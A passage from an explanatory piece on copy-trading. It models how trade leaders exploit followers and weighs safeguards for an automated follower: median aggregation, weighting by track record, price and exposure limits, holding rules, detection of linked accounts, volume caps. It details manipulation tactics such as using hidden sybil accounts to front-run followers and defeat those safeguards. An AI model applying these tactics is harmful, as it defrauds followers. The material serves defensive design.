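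| 2 | 22.5 | 0 | 68 | −11.25 | −34 |
| 3 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 2,025 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 68 | 0 | −11.25 | −34 |

In the second round, leader B makes so many units that everyone who sells anything loses money. Leader A makes nothing and loses nothing, so the imitator copies A and leaves the market. The two leaders then have the market to themselves for a round. They take turns bearing the small loss that drives the imitator out. If the leaders had separate owners, each would have to trust the other to take its turn, but one person who controlled both through sybil accounts would not have this problem.

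Imitation can still be safe in some larger games. Ueda (2022) proves in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* that "imitate if better" is unbeatable if every set of actions includes one that always earns its user at least as much as anyone else gets. For example, suppose people choose whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone equally. Someone who pays nothing never does worse than the others, so an imitator can protect itself by copying that person. Followers of a meme coin's early buyers have no such safe action to copy, because buying the coin is profitable only for those who do it first.

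The experiment also had only one imitator in each market, whereas a copy-trading leader can profit from the combined orders of many followers.

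## Designing an agent that copies a leader more safely

In the market game, imitators were safe because copying a winner removed the winner's advantage. Software that copies trades lacks this protection, so its builder has to add safeguards. Each safeguard reduces the profit that makes copying attractive, and a leader who learns about it may find a way around it.

### When copying is worth the risk

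Suppose a leader's honest trades earn 4 percent, the imitation penalty takes 2 percentage points of that, and a trap costs the follower 20 percent. If p is the chance that a trade is a trap, copying is profitable on average only when:

**2(1 − p) > 20p**

The chance of a trap must therefore be below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The limit falls quickly as the imitation penalty rises.

| Imitation penalty | Follower's gain on an honest trade | Highest acceptable chance of a trap |
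|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3% | 13.0% |
| 2 points | 2% | 9.1% |
| 3 points | 1% | 4.8% |
| 3.5 points | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 4 points | 0% | 0% |

More followers usually mean a higher penalty, because their orders push up the price that later followers pay. Having more followers also increases the leader's profit from a trap, which is λLF in the worked example near the beginning. So as a leader becomes more popular, its followers can afford fewer traps, and the leader has more reason to set them.

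A follower can't observe p and has to estimate it. A leader that set traps in 9 percent of its trades, the limit, would have a 15 percent chance of making 20 trades in a row without one. It takes 32 clean trades to bring that chance below 5 percent. A system like the three-agent one for meme coins could help with the estimate, but Luo and colleagues did not test that system against a leader who adapts.

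A leader that knows the limit can stay just below it. If it sets a trap once in 12 trades, a follower that stakes $100 each time makes $22 on the other 11 and loses $20 on the trap. The follower keeps copying because it is still $2 ahead, but it has lost most of what it gained. The leader could also trade honestly in small amounts and save the trap for a large trade. If the follower matches the leader's size, a trap on a trade ten times larger than usual loses as much as 100 honest trades of the usual size earn.

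### Combining several leaders

A follower can avoid depending on one leader by copying several. Suppose five honest leaders each hold between 8 and 12 percent of their money in a coin. If the follower copies their average position, a dishonest leader who replaces one of them can raise it a lot by claiming to have all its money in the coin. The median, the middle value when the positions are in order, is much harder to move. In the table, dishonest leaders take the place of the honest leaders with the smallest positions, which is the worst case for the follower.

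| Dishonest leaders | Positions in order (%) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10.0 | 10 |
| One | 9, 10, 11, 12, 100 | 28.4 | 11 |
| Two | 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | 46.6 | 12 |
| Three | 11, 12, 100, 100, 100 | 64.6 | 100 |

If an agent copies the median position of five leaders, one or two dishonest leaders cannot push it outside the range of the honest positions. Three can set it to any value, and so can one person who controls three of the five accounts. TraderWagon let each leader publish six portfolios, so a follower that copied the top five could have been copying one person.

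Computer scientists face the same problem when many computers train a model together and some send false results. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that no method of combining the results is reliable unless more than half of the participants are honest. It measures the worst possible squared error as a multiple of the variance among the honest participants. With n participants, f of them dishonest, the multiple for any method is at least:

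**f / (n − 2f)**

With five leaders, the best possible guarantee is one-third if one leader is dishonest and 2 if two are, which is six times weaker even though most of the leaders are still honest. The guarantees for the median cover the worst case, so they hold even if the dishonest leaders know the method and work together.

Dishonest participants can still do some damage without standing out. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack in which they submit values within the normal spread of honest ones, but far enough from the centre to shift the result. In the example with two dishonest leaders, claiming to hold 12 percent moves the median to 12, just as claiming 100 percent does.

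A leader that wants to sell to its followers may not need an extreme result. If two honest leaders hold 10 percent in a coin and two hold none, the fifth leader decides whether the followers buy. A dishonest leader could wait for such a split, buy the coin through another account, and then trigger the followers' orders with its own visible purchase.

The median also discards good ideas. If only one of five leaders has found a valuable asset, the median position in it is zero and the follower doesn't buy it. If each leader holds a different coin, the follower buys none of them. The guarantee also weakens when a follower takes a separate median for each asset in a large portfolio. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (2026), the error bound grows with the square root of the number of separate values.

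### Leaders who make the same mistakes

Five honest leaders give less protection than their number suggests if they tend to be wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, where n is the size of the group and γ is the correlation between its members:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)**

With a correlation of 0.5, five leaders are worth 1.7 independent ones, and adding more leaders cannot bring the total above 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand leaders are worth about ten independent ones.

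AI leaders may be much more alike than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were worth only 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as a single model, while three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar problem in another task, evaluating answers, where nine language models were worth about two independent judges and established ways of combining their votes could not make up the difference.

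When the leaders' positions are correlated, the median is still guaranteed to lie between the honest positions, but all of those may be wrong. A manipulator who can't control three of the five leaders might mislead three honest ones with the same fake news story. The leaders may also be copying one another, or all copying a sixth account, in which case the follower has only one opinion to use.

A builder should therefore choose leaders whose past mistakes came at different times. Using different AI models is not enough, as the trading signals show. Someone with several sybil accounts could get past this check by giving each a different record, then having them all make the same trade once followers trust them.

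### Weighting leaders by their records

A follower could give more weight to leaders that have been right more often. In a common method called multiplicative weights, the follower starts by giving every leader the same weight, then multiplies a leader's weight by a fixed number below 1 each time that leader is wrong.

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) tests this method mathematically against an opponent that adapts. An honest expert predicts correctly with probability μ, while a dishonest expert knows every answer in advance and tries to make the combined forecast as wrong as possible. If μ is 0.7, following the honest expert alone gives an average error of 30 percent.

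A dishonest expert that must plan all its lies in advance can't raise this figure in the long run. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) found in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* that such an expert can hardly do better than lie every time, which soon destroys its credibility.

An expert that can react to events does more harm. It lies while the two experts have equal weight. Once a lie has reduced its weight, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which makes the weights equal again, and then it lies again. If each mistake halves an expert's weight, this strategy raises the average error to 33.5 percent. Harsher penalties increase the error, to 38.6 percent if each mistake cuts the weight to a tenth, because the dishonest expert regains its lost weight just as quickly when the honest one is wrong. Bayraktar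 and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run error above 1 − μ², or 51 percent in this example.

An adaptive version of the method is provably as good as possible in the long run, so a builder should not use a fixed penalty. But the proof assumes that the follower learns the truth after every forecast. In trading, a leader can fake its record, and trades move the price, whereas forecasts do not.

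### Judging first and copying second

Copying becomes less useful as more agents do it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model in which some individuals learn about a changing world for themselves, which takes more effort, while others copy. Copiers do well when they are rare, but as they become more common, fewer individuals discover anything new and the copied information goes out of date. The population settles at a mixture in which copiers and learners do equally well, but no better than if everyone had learned alone. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

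*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) repeated the simulation with 1,000 agents and added an AI system that learns from all of them. The best behaviour had a 1 percent chance of changing at each step, and an agent learning alone found it about 63 percent of the time. After some agents had died and been replaced, about 58 percent of the population was behaving correctly, whether or not agents could copy the AI without a penalty.

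*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a way out of the paradox. A critical social learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and learns for itself if it doesn't. A conditional social learner tries to learn for itself first and copies only if that fails. If copying works 70 percent of the time and learning alone works 60 percent, either approach succeeds 88 percent of the time, because it fails only when both methods fail. They differ mainly in effort, since the critical learner has to learn for itself only 30 percent of the time.

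In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) compared critical and conditional learners in a simulated population of 6,400. When conditions varied from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour was often unsuitable, so critical learners often spent effort on both copying and learning for themselves. Conditional learners then did better in a wider range of cases, but critical learners kept their advantage where learning for oneself took a lot of effort.

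Followers in a market resemble individuals in a varied environment, because the price that made the leader's trade worthwhile may no longer be available to them. Copying can also cost more than analysis. On a $1,000 trade, a 2 percent imitation penalty costs $20, while a language model might analyse the trade for a few cents. A trading agent should therefore usually judge a trade itself first and copy the leader only when its own judgement is weak.

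An agent could first estimate what an asset is worth, and how sure it is, before seeing any leader's trades, rankings or follower counts. It would look at what leaders had done only if its estimate was too uncertain. An agent that was confident in its estimates for 60 percent of its opportunities would copy at most 40 percent of the time. If every follower did the same, a leader that couldn't tell which trades they would copy would lose about 60 percent of its expected profit from exploiting them. The main danger for the follower is overconfidence, since an agent that wrongly trusts its own estimate will ignore a leader who knows better.

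Collins and colleagues found that the population did better when agents could reject the AI's answer after seeing it, though the improvement was smaller in a fast-changing world. The population did no better when agents decided in advance whether to consult the AI, although they relied on it much less. Agents also needed to keep their own skills, because part of the benefit disappeared when each use of the AI made an agent 10 percent worse at learning alone. At that rate, seven uses would cut an agent's chance of learning successfully alone from 63 percent to 30 percent.

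None of these models includes a leader who deceives its followers. In these models, an agent can also tell whether a copied behaviour works before settling on it, but the buyer of a coin may find out only after losing money. An agent can check some things in advance, for example by doing a trial run of a transaction to see what tokens it would deliver. But a leader who knew that an agent copied only when unsure would choose bait that is hard to judge, such as a coin created seconds earlier.

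### Random delays and order sizes

A follower gains little protection by randomizing its order sizes. In the worked example, the leader's profit is λLF, so its average profit depends only on the average of F. If the followers bought either 1,000 or 3,000 shares with equal probability, instead of always buying 2,000, the leader would make either $500 or $1,500 and still average $1,000.

Random delays are more useful because they force the leader to hold its shares for longer, and the price might fall during that time. But a leader with many followers can still predict how they will act as a group. If 2,000 followers each bought at a random moment within the next hour, usually between 48 and 52 percent would have bought after half an hour. Sending orders privately, where a market allows it, hides them from other traders but not from a leader who knows they are coming.

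Delay can also cost more than it saves, especially on pump.fun, where waiting even one second can turn a profit into a loss. But someone copying an investor's quarterly holdings reports could wait a random number of days at little cost, because the reports are already weeks old.

The follower gains more by not waiting for the leader to sell. Suppose half of the followers in the worked example sell at times they chose in advance, which happen to fall before the leader sells. The leader then sells at an average of $11.25 instead of $12.25, and its profit falls from $1,000 to $500. But a leader who expected this would sell as soon as its followers had bought. To sell before the leader, the followers would have to sell almost immediately, which would also cost them most of the gain from an honest trade.

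Neither Luo and colleagues nor Jia and Sun tested random delays or sizes, so these estimates rest on the simple model of price impact.

### Limits on price and exposure

A price limit works even when the follower doesn't know whether a leader is honest. In the worked example, the leader pays an average of $10.25 a share. If its followers refuse to pay more than 5 percent above that, they can buy only about 262 shares, instead of 2,000, before the price reaches their limit. The leader's profit drops from $1,000 to $131. With a different order size, the leader could make at most $132.

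The same limit reduces the followers' profit when the leader is honest. If the share were really worth $15, they would make about $1,150 instead of $7,000. Such rules can be very selective in practice. Trading with real money, Jia and Sun's program recorded 1,384 possible purchases and made only 20, though the price limit was only one of several reasons it rejected the rest.

A leader with a second account can get around a limit based on the price of its visible trade. Suppose it secretly buys 2,000 shares, pushing the price from $10 to $12, and then visibly buys one share at $12. Followers with a 5 percent limit will pay up to $12.60 and buy 600 shares. The hidden account then sells its 2,000 shares for $1,200 more than it paid. A better limit would use the price from before any unusual buying began, or the follower's own estimate of what the asset is worth. But it would also reject some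 honest leaders' trades, because informed traders often push up the price too.

Limits on exposure control how much the follower can lose in a trap. If the follower stakes a fixed amount on each trade, the leader can't make it buy more by trading in larger amounts. The builder should also limit the total stake in each asset. Otherwise, someone with ten leader accounts could get the follower to buy the same coin ten times without breaking the limit for any one leader. A loss limit on the follower's own account adds some protection if these measures fail. Narrow permissions also help, since an agent that lets a contract move all its tokens could lose them all despite its trading limits.

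Jia and Sun's $1 orders were too small to test how a leader would respond to such limits.

### Making leaders hold what they recommend

Followers could also ask leaders to prove that they believe in their own trades. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009) that people learning from someone look for actions that person would have reason to avoid if they didn't believe what they were saying. For example, someone who claims a mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing after eating one.

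For a trader, the equivalent is to buy the asset and keep it. A platform could require a leader to hold its position until its followers have had a chance to sell. If the leader in the worked example had no second account, it would then make nothing by exploiting them. Locking the leader's shares until a known date would not be enough, because the leader could still sell on that date before its followers did.

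This rule would also burden honest leaders, because they could not sell promptly on bad news. Those who trade quickly would probably leave. The American short-swing rule has a similar drawback.

A leader can defeat the holding requirement by using a second account. For example, a hidden account could buy 500 shares before the visible account buys 1,000 and holds those shares as required.

| Account | Buys at an average of | Sells at an average of | Profit or loss |
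|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden account, 500 shares | $10.25 | $13.25 | +$1,500 |
| Followers, 2,000 shares | $12.50 | $12.00 | −$1,000 |
| Visible leader, 1,000 shares | $11.00 | $10.50 | −$500 |

The leader's owner makes $1,000 in total, the same as without the visible purchase. The visible account paid for its display, but the money went to the hidden account. Under this model of price impact, the result is the same however many shares the visible account has to hold. A larger requirement only means that the owner needs more money and pays more in fees.

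The possible deception that Sethi describes on Polymarket would have worked similarly, with a losing bet as the display. A costly display is therefore good evidence only if the leader can't recover the cost elsewhere.

### Finding linked accounts

Platforms need to look for hidden accounts, which defeat many of these safeguards. A platform can compare identity documents, devices, sources of money and trading patterns. An outside follower on a blockchain can usually see only the transfers and trades.

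Leaders have already adapted to such checks on pump.fun, where some spread their purchases across new wallets that are hard to connect.

Looser checks catch more linked accounts but also flag many innocent ones. A platform with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would produce about 500 false alarms. If ten pairs really had the same owner and the test found them all, 98 percent of the flagged pairs would still be false alarms. It would be better to start with accounts that repeatedly buy just before a leader's followers do and sell just after, then check only those against the leader.

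*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a reputation system with a mathematical guarantee that holds under very pessimistic assumptions. The more fake accounts such a system must withstand, the less it can learn from each honest one. Platforms may be tempted to keep their tests secret instead, an approach the paper compares to cryptography before it had a formal theory.

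### Capping copied volume

A platform can reduce the leader's profit by limiting the total money used to copy its trades. eToro and Bybit already have caps, but these are based on the number of copiers or the copiers' money, neither of which measures how far the copiers' orders would move the price of a particular asset.

A better cap would depend on price impact and fees. In the worked example, each share that the followers buy adds $0.001 to the price. If the leader pays a 1 percent fee when it buys and when it sells, the fees total about 20 cents a share, so the followers together have to buy more than about 200 shares before the leader profits. A cap of 200 shares would remove the incentive, but a market with lower fees would need a tighter cap.

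The cap would also reduce the imitation penalty for followers who got a place. But it would exclude other followers, and places with the best leaders would run out first. The cap would have to apply to each asset across all leaders. Otherwise, someone could open several leader accounts and use the full allowance for each. On a public blockchain, followers who use other services could still copy the same wallet, and the platform could not count them.

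### Ranking leaders by what their followers earn

In the worked example, the leader makes nearly 20 percent while its followers lose about 4 percent. Ranking leaders by their followers' returns rather than their own would demote this account instead of promoting it. Followers' returns also reflect fees and delays, so they are closer to what a new follower can expect.

The calculation should weight followers by how much money they have invested. Suppose 20 real followers lose 4.3 percent each, and the leader adds 20 fake followers with $10 apiece that each gain 20 percent. The unweighted average is then a gain of almost 8 percent, while the average weighted by money is still a loss of about 4 percent.

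Bybit's default ranking already gives larger followers more weight, but it covers only a short period and favours leaders with many copiers. A percentage return measured over several months would be harder to distort. A leader could still fund larger fake followers and pass profits to them from another of its accounts, paying little more than the trading fees.

A platform could get around fake followers by running small test accounts that copy leaders and look like any other customer. The results would take time to become reliable. If returns on individual trades typically vary by 10 percentage points, it takes about 25 trades to distinguish an average loss of 4 percent from bad luck. If a leader set traps that caused that loss on only one trade in ten, and its followers broke even on average on the rest, it could go undetected for about 2,500 trades.

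The platform would learn faster by comparing the test account with the leader on the same trade. Market news affects both in much the same way, so a large gap in their returns is easier to spot than a loss. In a trap like the one in the worked example, the gap would be about 24 percentage points, far more than the usual imitation penalty. The comparison would not catch a leader that took its profit through a hidden account, because the visible account could lose as much as its followers did.
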